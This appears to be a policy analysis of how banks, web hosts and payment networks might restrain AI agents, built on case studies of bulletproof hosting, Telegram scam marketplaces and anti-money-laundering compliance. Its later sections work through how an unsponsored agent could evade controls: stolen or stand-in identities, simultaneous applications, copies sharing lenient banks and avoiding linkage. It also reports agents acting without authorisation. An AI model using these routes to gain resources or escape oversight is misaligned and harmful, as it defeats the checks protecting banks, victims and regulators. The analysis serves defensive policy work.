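With so many sellers, prices stayed low. A virtual server typically cost $35 a month from an abuse-tolerant host and $25 from an ordinary one, and a dedicated machine cost $146 rather than $95. Russian importers paid much larger premiums for some sanctioned goods. When many lenient suppliers compete, none can charge the high prices that the last tax haven can in Elsayyad and Konrad's model.

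After complaints, upstream providers shut down only 15–23% of abuse-tolerant servers before the lease ended. Customers had paid in advance and got no refund, so they rented for shorter periods when they expected trouble. For the riskiest uses, the typical lease was 31 days, and a customer whose server was cut off typically lost six days, worth about $34 at the typical price of $174 a month. A customer with a backup could treat this as a normal business expense and rent another server.

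### Thin profits

The bulletproof host MaxiDed took in only $3.4 million over seven years, despite the industry's reputation for being lucrative. After paying merchants and upstream providers, it had about $280,000 left, and it still had to pay its staff. It lost money in both 2017 and 2018. If its recorded costs had been 9% higher, the $280,000 would have disappeared. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even slightly higher costs could make such a host unsustainable.

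But MaxiDed's owners had another reason to keep it running. They used its servers for a file-sharing site that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material and made about $4.4 million in profit. The site never paid its server bills, which reached about $400,000. A host that supports a more profitable crime may survive a rise in costs that would bankrupt an independent one.

Pressure on payments had a limited effect. MaxiDed found PayPal much harder to use from 2015 and gave it up in early 2018, but by then many customers were paying in bitcoin. The police closed the host by seizing its servers and arresting two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. The merchants who offered servers through MaxiDed probably lost only the money it still owed them, and could offer the same servers on another marketplace.

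### Sanctions on hosting companies

Governments have also tried to cut bulletproof hosts off from their suppliers. In early 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, for helping ransomware groups such as LockBit, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Nearly five months later it sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). Aeza's customers had included Doppelganger, a pro-Russian influence operation.

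The sanctions froze Aeza's American assets and prohibited Americans from dealing with it. Less than three weeks later, on 20 July, the security company Silent Push saw some of Aeza's IP addresses begin moving to a network run by a company called Hypercore. A block of addresses can move to another network without any change to the websites that use it, so customers may not have noticed.

In November 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a company based in Britain, as a front for Aeza. Britain also sanctioned Aeza. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the United States that month also sanctioned people who had led or supported Aeza, along with another bulletproof host, Media Land, its leaders and three sister companies.

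Aeza's replacement network had therefore been available for about four months before sanctions reached it. The shell-company tests showed that a new company is easy to obtain, and an upstream provider that checks names against a sanctions list won't find a company that hasn't been listed yet. Keeping the same addresses made the move easier for customers but also visible to investigators. A reseller like MaxiDed, with servers at hundreds of providers, would have been much harder to trace.

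The move shows how quickly Aeza could start using another network, but not how many customers it lost. The later sanctions on individuals may matter more than those on Hypercore, since a person can't change identity as easily as a company can.

### The closure of Huione Guarantee

Several of the largest illicit marketplaces have used the messaging app Telegram as their host, operating through its chat groups. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary by Tom Robinson of the blockchain analytics company Elliptic, describes these "guarantee" marketplaces, where merchants sell stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money-laundering services to people who run online scams. Each merchant leaves a deposit that the marketplace can use to compensate a cheated customer. Payments are in USDT, a dollar-linked stablecoin issued by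 Tether.

Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian conglomerate, was the largest of these marketplaces. It handled at least $31 billion, compared with $216 million for Silk Road, the best-known early drug market on the dark web. In May 2025 FinCEN moved to name its parent group a primary money-laundering concern, as it had done with the Latvian bank ABLV. Telegram removed thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels on 13 May, and the marketplace announced it was closing.

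ABLV's customers had to look for another bank, but Huione already had a replacement ready. It had bought 30% of a rival, Tudou Guarantee, the previous December, according to The Hacker News (2026), and it now encouraged merchants to move there. They did so immediately, according to a June Elliptic report covered in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, reported that the number of Tudou users rose 30% early on.

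Huione also continued to profit from the trade, because Tudou's merchants used its payment business, Huione Pay. Huione Pay's payment volume rose 50% after the ban and then settled about 10% above its earlier level, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*.

Telegram had removed the channels of another large rival, Xinbi Guarantee, on the same day, but Xinbi opened new ones. Its daily inflows nearly doubled between 12 May and 22 December, according to TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics company. Smaller markets grew even faster in the first weeks. Elliptic's figures, reported by ForkLog, show that by mid-June activity had almost tripled at one of them and more than quadrupled at another.

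The trade as a whole recovered within months. The security expert Schneier, in *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*, quotes a *Wired* report on Elliptic's later analysis, which found only a brief drop before these markets grew larger than ever. Tudou and Xinbi together were handling close to $2 billion a month. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* reports that Tudou's activity had fallen by more than 70% by late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Elliptic's analysis. Consistent with that analysis, it also reports that Xinbi had grown a great deal, while Huione Guarantee had lost almost all of its business.

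Merchants could move easily because their customers already used Telegram and held USDT. A merchant only had to join another group and pay a new deposit. Spam sellers, by contrast, could not get most shoppers to pay without a card.

### Darknet markets

Earlier closures on the dark web had similar results. Vu and colleagues note that when the FBI shut Silk Road in 2013, the drug trade split among several smaller markets. The FBI's seizure of RaidForums in 2022 led to at least three successors. Police action against services that sell denial-of-service attacks cut the number of attacks significantly, but that market also recovered quickly. Lawfare quotes the analytics company Chainalysis as saying that closing markets such as Hydra has dispersed their users without ending the trade.

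A study of 16 anonymous marketplaces, cited by Noroozian and colleagues, found that closing a marketplace may be less effective than pursuing its most important merchants. Merchants who lose a marketplace can take their goods and experience to another unless the police arrest them. In a coordinated operation against AlphaBay and Hansa, police therefore also identified many of the buyers and sellers. In the earlier model of an agent's search for a bank, pursuing merchants corresponds to raising the chance that an attempt ends the search for good. Vu and colleagues similarly doubt that court orders against Kiwi Farms' suppliers would work unless the authorities could also stop or deter the people who maintained the forum.

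### What later closures did

Tudou Guarantee closed its Telegram groups in January 2026, after handling $14.6 billion. The United States and Britain had imposed sanctions on the Prince Group, a business empire accused of running scam centres, and its chairman had just been arrested. RUSI attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese law enforcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Tudou's gambling business was still running, so Elliptic could not yet tell whether the whole company would close. In April, Huione Group's chairman was extradited to China.

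Xinbi again gained the most. Robinson told The Hacker News that a similar number of markets were still operating. RUSI later put Xinbi's volume at $35 million a day, or a little over $1 billion a month. That is well below the nearly $2 billion that Xinbi and Tudou had handled together, so the second closure may have reduced the trade, unless smaller markets made up the difference.

All these marketplaces depended on the same two providers, Telegram and Tether. Robinson argues that closing one marketplace at a time is futile while both continue to serve the others. Telegram had become more lenient since May 2025. When asked why it had not closed Xinbi's new channels, Telegram said it no longer prohibited guarantee markets, because they gave Chinese users a way around their government's limits on moving money abroad.

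The United States acted against the Xinbi marketplace in September 2026, six months after Britain sanctioned it. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that a court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels and that its main channel went offline. More than 4,600 vendors had been using the marketplace the week before. *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (U.S. Department of the Treasury) announced accompanying sanctions on Xinbi and on the developers of a payment app and a messaging app that it allegedly relied on.

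With Tether's help, the authorities also seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. That was only about a day and a half of Xinbi's usual volume, but it showed merchants that USDT held on Xinbi was no longer safe. Xinbi responded by announcing a move to a stablecoin that is harder to seize.

Xinbi had also been preparing to leave Telegram. TRM Labs found that Xinbi's own payment app took in more than $94.6 million in its first month, around the end of 2025. Robinson expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make this very difficult. Its merchants would have to persuade customers to follow them to a new app and a new currency, which Huione's merchants never had to do.

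## What changes when the customer is an AI agent?

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that sends emails and books travel for its user. It can also give advice about money, because users can connect their bank and investment accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data to apps. By late October several of the largest American banks and brokers had publicly said they were restricting such agents, while other firms were encouraging their use.

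### Who refused and who accepted

| Firm | Policy on outside AI agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | May not log in to retail customers' accounts, but customers may share data through open-banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | May not log in with a customer's password or move money, but will be able to look up balances and research through a connection Schwab controls |
| Citigroup | May not log in to customers' accounts or trade directly on its digital platform |
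| Bank of America | Restricted, and its chief executive wants a person to help authorise any payment |
| Scalable Capital, a German bank | May analyse portfolios and place trades the user approves, but not make payments or withdraw money |
| Ant International, a payments company | May use a business account within permissions the business sets |

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, announced the bank's position to investors on 13 October, saying, "You don't want rogue agents" (Hong, 2026). AI agents had recently got into several websites without authorisation, including a US government portal for health data.

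Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of customers' assets, described its own restrictions the next day. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in a television interview that neither Schwab nor the customer could control Muse once it had the password, so "something could go wrong and who's liable?" (quoted in McKay, 2026, *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*). Wurster did not object to AI as such. Some Schwab customers already traded with AI models through connections that let the firm check each request.

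No US federal statute fully settles how an agent's developer, the firm that deploys it and its user should share a loss, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news agency. Dimon said customers who let an outside agent into their account must take responsibility for that decision. By December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

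Large banks may also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could constantly compare interest rates and move their users' money to whichever account paid most. American current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, or $10 a year on $10,000, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3–5%, or at least $330. The head of Wells Fargo called the worry completely overblown, since customers can already switch online in minutes. If Sløk is right, agents threaten the banks that hold the most cheap deposits and help the rivals that want to attract those deposits.

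Some smaller American banks did let agents into accounts. Yang writes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that a customer's choice of bank makes a big difference to what an agent such as Muse can do for them. The more welcoming firms also included a large one, Ant International, which connects 150 million merchants to digital wallets with about two billion user accounts. In September it introduced an account designed for agents.

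Ant's Account for Agent belongs to a business, which decides what its agent may do with the money. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can step in. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), Ant also covers all losses if someone tricks the agent with a malicious prompt or the agent misreads an instruction. Dimon wanted customers to bear the risk of using an outside agent, whereas Ant was willing to take on much of that risk to win customers.

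### Known customers and unknown ones

All of these policies cover agents that act for known customers. Muse acts for someone who already has a bank account in their own name, and the business behind an Ant account remains Ant's customer. If the agent spends too much, the bank knows which customer to contact.

The split supports two premises of the weakest-link objection: banks differed in strictness, and JPMorgan's refusal did not bind anyone else. But the split doesn't show that customers moved as a result. Wurster said Schwab was blocking the big agents only "in the tens and twenties" of times a week, so few customers had much reason to change brokers.

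The split also doesn't show that any bank would knowingly serve an unsponsored agent. A small bank can let Muse pay a bill and still follow know-your-customer rules, but it would break them by opening an account for software with nobody behind it. The strict banks' policies are no better a guide, because a ban on outside agents in customers' accounts does little against an agent that opens an account under a stolen name. The bank believes that customer is a person.

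For unsponsored agents, the more useful evidence is about detection. Banks were struggling to tell customers, authorised software and misbehaving agents apart, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site Axios. Some agents had phoned bank call centres or done things their users had not asked for, and some customers had handed over their login details. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections.

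Two speakers at a banking conference in June had already warned that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Schwab's weekly count has the same limitation, because it includes only the agents Schwab recognised and would miss one that imitated its user well enough.

### Computing for sale without an identity check

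A project called Conway went much further in February 2026 by courting agents that had no known customer. Its founders were responding to the cost of OpenClaw, popular software that wakes an agent at set intervals to look for work and do it. Each time the agent wakes, it has to pay to use an AI model, and running all night on a leading company's model can produce a large bill.

Conway made the agent pay for its own computing. Its open-source template, the Automaton, checks its tasks and the balance of its own cryptocurrency wallet. It economises when money is short and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway Cloud sold servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, so that such an agent could buy computing without a person's help. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports that a buyer needed no account, identity check or human registration.

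Little of the technology was new. Agents already had wallets, and a payment standard called x402 already let software pay for online services. Bankless wrote that it was "yet to be verified" whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale, so its launch shows only that someone was willing to offer the service. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that running agents with so little human oversight was a step in the wrong direction. The developer Nader Dabit defended the project as the kind of odd experiment that had often moved cryptocurrency forward.

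A host that asks for no identity accepts almost anyone who can pay. But it still has suppliers of its own, and so do its customers:

- The issuer of a stablecoin may be able to freeze it, as Tether's help in the Xinbi seizure showed.
- Servers need internet addresses and networks to carry their traffic.
- If the marketplace resells a leading company's AI model, that company can cut it off. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that is already running on the marketplace's own machines.
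- The people who run the marketplace can face sanctions or arrest, as the alleged owner of the bulletproof host MaxiDed did.
- Someone has to put the first money in the agent's wallet, and after that the agent has to find customers who will pay it.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, wrote in 2024 that it saw no decisive barrier to AI agents obtaining computing power. The history of web hosting supports this view, since abusive customers have long found cheap servers. An agent would probably have more trouble with services that must verify their customers' identities.

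### Applications that cost almost nothing

In the search model, each approach to a gatekeeper succeeds with probability a and ends the search for good with probability d. A person may also just give up, because filling in forms is tedious and each refusal is discouraging. Let q be the probability that a refused customer gives up before trying again. The chance of eventual success is then:

S = a / [1 − (1 − a − d)(1 − q)]

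Suppose a is 1% and d is 0.5%. A person with a 5% chance of giving up after each refusal succeeds about 16% of the time, while an agent that never gives up succeeds 67% of the time. The agent is no more convincing and no harder to catch, so a and d are the same for both. It succeeds more often because applying takes so little effort that it can keep trying until it is accepted or caught.

AI agents can also submit more applications on the same budget. The 100 applications that cost $5,000 in the earlier example would cost $100 at $1 each. But the saving is mostly in labour. If a convincing forged passport costs $40, the agent still has to buy another whenever a bank recognises the last one.

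Gatekeepers are automating too, which shortens delays for every customer. Ant's payment service for merchants, Antom, used to require some sellers in South-East Asia to fill in 20–40 fields by hand, wait three to seven days for a review and spend another five to ten days connecting their systems. Its AI agent can reduce this to minutes, according to 中金在线's *Forrester：蚂蚁国际全栈AI产品 支付撬动智能体商业* (2026), a summary of a blog post by the research firm Forrester. Ant expected 95% of new merchants to join within an hour by the end of 2026. Faster checks aren't necessarily weaker, but spam sellers could lose days or weeks of sales while changing banks, and a service like this removes most of that delay.

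Software can also apply everywhere at once. With a at 1% and d at 10%, an agent that applies to one bank at a time has a 9% chance of success, because a bank will probably identify it and warn the others before any accepts it. If it applies to 100 banks in the same minute, before any of them can warn the others, the chance that at least one accepts it rises to 63%. About ten of the banks should also identify it. If they share the warning and the accepting bank closes the account, the agent will have had the account only until the warning arrived. Applying simultaneously therefore helps most when an agent needs the account for only a few hours.

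### Small needs, at least at first

A single agent renting a server might need a few hundred dollars a month, far less than a sanctioned country or a spam seller. It can use a bank or payment service too small for larger evaders, so more of its approaches can lead to something useful, which raises a. Small payments also attract less attention, which lowers d.

But an agent needs more to expand than to survive, so expanding is harder. Suppose that running one copy of a capable agent costs $50 a day, or $1,500 a month. A lenient bank that can move $50,000 a month without anyone noticing could support 33 copies. A thousand copies would cost $1.5 million a month and need 30 such banks. The thirtieth would be harder to find than the first if few banks are lenient, and a mistake at any of the 30 could alert the authorities.

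### No passport to show and nobody to arrest

An unsponsored agent has no passport, can't visit a branch and has no face of its own to show on a video call. At a bank that checks these things properly, *a* is close to zero unless the agent uses someone else's identity. These limits matter less at gatekeepers that don't ask for identification, and some company-formation firms didn't.

Stealing identities is one option. Hong describes a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about a crime campaign in which three open-source AI agents allegedly worked together. They breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of those organisations. A stolen card number can pay for a server until the cardholder notices, but it won't open a bank account. Using it also gives the cardholder a reason to complain, which raises d.

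The agent could also pay a person to open the account. That raises the agent's chances considerably, because the passport is genuine and the person can answer the bank's questions. Some gatekeepers in the earlier tests didn't specify that they wanted the real owner's documents. But the stand-in may talk to the police, keep the money or demand more of it. The stand-in also makes the agent look like a delegated one, although they may have no idea what it is doing and no way to stop it.

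Having no body helps an agent once someone has identified it. Police can't arrest software, and seizing one server does little if copies are running on others. The agent may lose only an account and a false name in a situation that would end a human's search for a lenient provider.

This can make d much lower than the rate at which banks recognise the agent. Suppose banks recognise it in 10% of approaches and wrongly accept it in 1%. If recognition always stops the agent, it has a 9% chance of success. If only one recognition in ten leads to someone shutting down every copy, d falls to 1% and the agent's chance of success rises to 50%, even though the banks' checks are just as good.

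The opposite is true of a delegated agent. It can show its user's passport, so a is high for ordinary business, but investigators can find the user if something goes wrong.

### Copies that share what they learn

People looking for a lenient gatekeeper already get help from others. Spam sellers used forums, and the French heiress with undeclared Swiss accounts had a wealth manager to suggest other havens. Copies of an agent could help one another faster and more completely, since each can pass on every form it filled in and every answer it received. If they share a goal, they also have no reason to charge for the information or withhold it.

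In the earlier example, 99 banks each accept an unwanted agent 0.1% of the time and one accepts it 50% of the time. For an agent that picks banks at random, a is about 0.6%. For a copy that knows which bank is lenient, a is 50%. If d is 5% at every bank, the agent picking at random has about an 11% chance of success and the informed copy has about a 91% chance. Sharing information raises a for every copy after the first, even if no bank relaxes its rules.

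The same knowledge can also expose the copies, because if hundreds of them go to one small bank, its business will change in ways a supervisor can see. Foreign deposits were visibly concentrated at Danske's Estonian branch, for example, though the authorities were slow to act. Copies of one model may also write similar emails or make the same mistake on a form, so a bank that learns to recognise one of them could recognise the rest. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) raises similar worries, warning that banks need to defend themselves as agents become more collaborative, creative and fast.

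### Records that link agents

Payment companies have begun planning records that would identify agents across the industry. In September 2026, Ant, Mastercard and Visa announced work on a shared "know your agent" framework. According to Ant International (2026), it would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, assess the agent's security and behaviour, and monitor its transactions continuously. Two weeks earlier, China's state-backed payment association had issued guidelines with a similar name (Caixin, *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments*, 2026).

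Ant's account for agents is meant to show which agent made a payment, who authorised it, and whether it matched what that person intended. It combines the agent's identity, authorisation, actions and payments in one verifiable record, partly by using a blockchain. According to 中金在线, Ant's chief innovation officer, Yang Jiangming, said that the whole network will block a malicious agent once one participant detects it. This would raise d sharply, because an agent detected by one participant could no longer succeed with any other.

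Under the joint announcement, each network would keep its own verification and make its own decisions, and the three companies were still exploring common principles. Ant might therefore receive a warning from Visa without having to refuse anyone.

Shared recognition can also raise the chance that a network accepts a harmful agent. Yang said that an agent certified in one system would be usable throughout the ecosystem. If a careless certifier approves a harmful agent, other networks may accept it with fewer checks of their own.

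An unsponsored agent would have no reason to register. A gatekeeper that required a credential from every agent could turn it away, but the agent could then pose as a human customer. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, an AI customer-service company, to make clear when a personal agent is acting for someone. It covers how an agent identifies itself and gets its user's permission, according to a Sierra press release that Hong quotes. Such a system makes honest agents easier to serve, but it exposes a dishonest one only if the gatekeeper can detect software that hasn't identified itself, which banks were already finding difficult.

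Agents that avoid registration leave other traces. Many stablecoin payments appear on public ledgers, which analytics companies used to measure the trade on Xinbi. Account applications from copies of the same agent may also share an internet address, a phone number or a turn of phrase. Investigators at Danske used shared details like these to connect suspicious customers, but they had all the files in one place. If 100 copies each apply to a different bank, each bank sees only one of the applications and can't compare it with the others.

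Links of this kind make a large group of copies more fragile. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 2% chance of exposure each month. If nothing connects them, about 98 should still be operating after a month. If exposing one exposes them all, the group has only about a 13% chance of getting through the month. Copies could reduce the danger by using separate wallets, servers and identities, but they would have to pay for each and would lose some of the savings that made their search so cheap.

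## How much coverage is realistic, and what does partial coverage achieve?

Anti-money-laundering rules are a good guide to how far a restriction on AI agents could spread, because governments have spent more than three decades trying to make banks everywhere check their customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets those rules, began in 1989 as a project of a few rich countries. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards.

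FATF itself is much smaller. In April 2022 it had 37 jurisdictions and two regional organisations as members, and the member countries produced about 85% of the world's GDP. Nine regional bodies promote the standards elsewhere. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2025), Russia's membership of FATF was still suspended in November 2025, but Russia remained bound by the standards and still belonged to its regional body.

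### Compliance on paper and in practice

Assessors from FATF and the regional bodies check each country's laws against 40 recommendations. They also rate how well the system works as low, moderate, substantial or high. A moderate rating means the country still needs major improvements.

FATF (2022) combined the results for 120 countries with reviews published by the end of 2021. Here "effective" means a rating of substantial or high:

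| What assessors looked at | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory laws overall | 76% |
| Adequate laws on who owns companies | 52% |
| Effective supervision of firms | 10% |
| Effective transparency about who owns companies | 9% |
| Effective prevention by firms themselves | 3% |

Laws had improved quickly from 2012, when only 36% of countries had satisfactory ones. Practice lagged far behind, even in rich countries. No FATF member in the group was rated above moderate for prevention by firms.

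Banks did much better than other gatekeepers. In a sample of 59 countries, assessors found that banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks in 72%, while firms that set up companies and trusts did so in 6%. The low figure for these firms fits how easily Findley and colleagues found anonymous shell companies. Supervisors' penalties had limited or no effect in 59% of cases.

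These ratings describe whole countries, so they don't give the probability that a particular bank accepts an unwanted customer. A country with strict banks can still get a moderate rating because of its lawyers and estate agents. But the ratings show how much strictness varies between places that compete for the same customers. For example, FATF (2025) lists the effectiveness of supervision as substantial in Bermuda and low in the British Virgin Islands, both British territories that sell companies to foreigners.

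A newer round of reviews gives one rating to financial firms and their supervisors, and another to non-financial businesses and theirs. FATF (2026) rated Singapore substantial on both, both up from 2016, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. FATF (2026) rated Canada moderate on both, and FATF (2025) gave Belgium the same ratings. Belgium had fully or largely complied with 33 of the 40 recommendations on paper, according to ACAMS's *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025).

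Few countries have been through the new round, so broader measures are more useful for judging the trend. In the Basel AML Index, an annual ranking of money-laundering risk, the average effectiveness of countries' systems fell from 30% in 2021 to 28% in 2024. The score for prevention by firms fell from 24% to 22%, according to Family Wealth Report. In Europe, however, the European Banking Authority reviewed how all 40 of the region's supervisory authorities dealt with money laundering through banks and found that supervision was improving, according to Mondo Visione's *Anti-Money Laundering And Countering The Financing Of Terrorism Supervision Of Banks* (2025).

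### Does the grey list change behaviour?

FATF cannot fine a country. It relies mainly on publicity, through two lists. The "grey list" covers countries that it monitors closely while they fix serious failings, and the "black list" covers countries it considers high-risk. Other countries' banks are supposed to take the lists into account, so a listed country's banks may find it harder to keep correspondent accounts.

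The grey list had 22 countries in June 2026, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left it on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). That would leave 18 if FATF added none. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list. Together the two lists cover only about a tenth of the jurisdictions that have committed to the standards, so most countries with mediocre ratings face no pressure from being listed.

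Countries on the FATF grey list seem to act. Monaco joined it in June 2024 and had substantially completed its action plan by October 2026, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). A FATF annual report, as summarised by NGM, said that 15 listed countries had improved their supervision and how firms applied the rules. However, these are FATF's own judgements, and some of the countries might have improved without being listed.

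Leaving FATF's grey list also doesn't mean a country is safe. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index 2025* (2025) gave the Democratic Republic of the Congo one of the world's three highest risk scores less than a year before FATF removed it from the list. Both judgements can be right, because the index also counts corruption and political risk, while a country leaves the list by completing an agreed plan. But a bank in a country that has completed its plan may still be lenient. Findley and colleagues found that company-formation firms hardly changed their answers after a decade of new laws.

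FATF has tried to make the pressure more automatic. Under its current procedures, a country that doesn't fix its failings within three years of its review automatically faces a range of measures, which can include public criticism.

The spread of rules to cryptocurrency is probably a closer precedent for agents, because FATF had to add a new kind of business to an existing system when it extended its standards to crypto firms in 2019. By mid-2025, 99 of 205 jurisdictions had passed or were passing laws to make these firms send identifying information with payments, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF's sixth report on jurisdictions' compliance with FATF Recommendation 15* (2025). That is just under half after six years, and it includes laws not yet in force. Countries also reported difficulty with offshore crypto firms and with identifying who was running a crypto business.

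### Four kinds of rule for agents

A rule for agents could come from a legislature, the courts or the firms that run payment and computing networks. The proposals differ most in who could punish a firm that ignored them:

| Proposal | Who must comply | Who can punish a holdout | Who gains by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on dealing with unregistered agents | Firms within the country's reach | Its regulators and courts | Firms abroad, and sellers that want to avoid the cost of checks |
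| Identifiers for agents | Firms that join | Other participants, by refusing to deal with them | Sellers that want unidentified agents' business |
| Liability for counterparties | Firms that a court can reach | Victims, by suing | Firms with few assets to lose |
| Card-network or cloud-firm rules | Acquiring banks, merchants, cloud customers and resellers | The network or cloud firm | Banks and hosts that earn fees from refused customers |

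Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and her co-authors have proposed a registration system under which it would be unlawful to deal with an unregistered agent. An unsponsored agent could ignore a duty to register, but its bank or web host would have a business to lose. A government could therefore enforce the law against the bank or host without finding the agent.

A regulator would still have to notice the breach, and an unregistered agent's order can look just like a person's. If the law punishes only firms that knew they were dealing with an agent, firms have a reason not to ask. If it punishes every sale to an unregistered agent, they have a reason to make all their customers prove they are human. Regulators could catch some breaches by sending out unregistered agents of their own, much as Findley and colleagues emailed thousands of firms. Such a test is cheap and would show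 which gatekeepers were lenient, but it would not give the regulator any power over a host in another country.

Chan and colleagues' proposals for agent infrastructure depend less on punishment. They include linking an agent to a person or firm, identifiers that could carry information about the agent, separate channels for agents' traffic, and ways to undo an agent's actions. A shop that accepts only identified agents knows whom to contact when an order goes wrong, so it benefits even if its competitors don't require identification. But its policy does little for people harmed by an agent that shops elsewhere.

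A dishonest agent could still pose as a person, as it could with "know your agent" records. A participant that issued identifiers carelessly would be easier to catch, because its name would appear in the record.

Counterparty liability would make a bank or host pay for harm caused by an agent it had served without proper checks. Varian's analysis favours a negligence rule over strict liability here, but either rule works only after a victim has noticed the harm and traced it. The firm must also have enough money to pay. Over seven years, the bulletproof host MaxiDed kept about $280,000 after paying its suppliers, so someone who lost $10 million to one of its customers could have recovered less than 3% of the loss. Governments could require hosts to carry insurance, but that would also raise costs for small, honest hosts and would not apply to hosts abroad.

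Card networks can reach further than most governments because their contracts bind acquiring banks around the world. They could use test agents to find merchants that serve unregistered agents, much as brand owners used test purchases against spam sellers. But the networks have often been reluctant to expel a bank or merchant.

Large cloud firms could likewise require a named person to answer for every agent on their machines, and make resellers apply the same rule. A cloud firm can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it may not know what it is for. A small agent could also move to another host, just as MaxiDed's merchants could choose from 394 upstream providers. The rule would do more to stop an agent from expanding, because running thousands of copies takes a lot of specialised chips, and few small hosts have many to rent.

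None of these proposals seems to have become binding law by late 2026. The closest thing to a general industry rule was the set of "know your agent" guidelines from China's payment association.

Much of the law needed for unsponsored agents already exists, because know-your-customer rules make no exception for software. Formal coverage in banking is therefore wide, and the main gap is between the rules and what banks do. Many web hosts have no comparable duty, so the main gap in hosting is in the law itself.

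Large banks in rich countries and the main card networks could plausibly enforce a rule on agents within a few years if governments pressed them. The record on money laundering and cryptocurrency suggests that getting similar laws passed in most countries would take closer to a decade, and that many small banks, payment agents and hosts would still be lenient after that. Covering nearly every firm in a layer looks realistic only where there are few firms.

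### What an incomplete barrier still does

An agent may have to pay more to use a lenient bank, and the extra cost matters most if the agent is trying to grow. Suppose an agent starts with $10,000, spends all its money each month and earns back $120 for every $100 it spends. With no fees, it has about $89,000 after a year. If a lenient payment processor takes 10% of its receipts, it has about $25,000. If the processor takes 20%, the agent gets back only $96 for every $100 it spends and is left with about $6,100.

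Fees on this scale are realistic, since Wirecard charged one of its customers 10%. A business with thin margins could not ignore them the way a buyer making one purchase could. That may be why higher costs hurt spam sellers more than they hurt the Russian state.

Delay can help too, provided that someone is looking for the agent. Let h be the chance each month that investigators stop the agent for good, and m the number of months it needs to reach its goal. If the chance is the same every month, the agent succeeds with probability (1 − h)ᵐ:

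| Months needed | Investigators stop 1% of agents a month | Investigators stop 10% of agents a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% |
| 12 | 89% | 28% |
| 24 | 79% | 8% |

Stretching the agent's plan from two months to a year lowers its chance of success by only nine percentage points if investigators rarely find such agents, but by 53 points if they find 10% a month. Refusals and investigation therefore make each other more useful. Kiwi Farms, for example, took eight weeks to come back reliably, but its opponents had mostly moved on by then.

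The extra steps a refused agent has to take also leave evidence. It might need a shell company, a stand-in or a chain of crypto payments, and any of these could link it to an earlier attempt. If most banks refuse such customers, their business gathers at a few visible firms, as Russian payments did at Heihe Rural Commercial Bank. A regulator may learn more by watching these firms than by closing them, although it has to tolerate some harm in the meantime.

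Incomplete coverage also worked fairly well against tax evasion, as the fall in hidden Danish wealth showed.

### Why a small foothold may be enough

The evidence for partial coverage comes mostly from customers who wanted to move a lot of money or reach a lot of people. But an agent may need only one server or one payment. A rule that cuts its spending from $500,000 a month to $50,000 does not prevent a $500 purchase.

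An agent can also use limited access to gain more. With a server and a little money, it could do ordinary freelance work online, pay someone to open a better account, and use that account to rent more servers. The growth example assumed a fixed return of 20% a month, but a more capable agent might earn much more and find ways to avoid the fees. If it got back $150 for every $100 it spent, a 20% fee would leave it with $120, enough to grow as fast as the agent in the example did without fees.

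Capability also affects the other numbers. A better agent can write more convincing applications, choose its stand-ins more carefully and keep its copies from resembling one another. The AI Futures Project's argument about superintelligence goes further, since an agent that could influence officials might get the rule itself relaxed. We can learn little about such an agent from the historical figures, because spam sellers and money launderers were often ingenious but not far more capable than the people trying to stop them.

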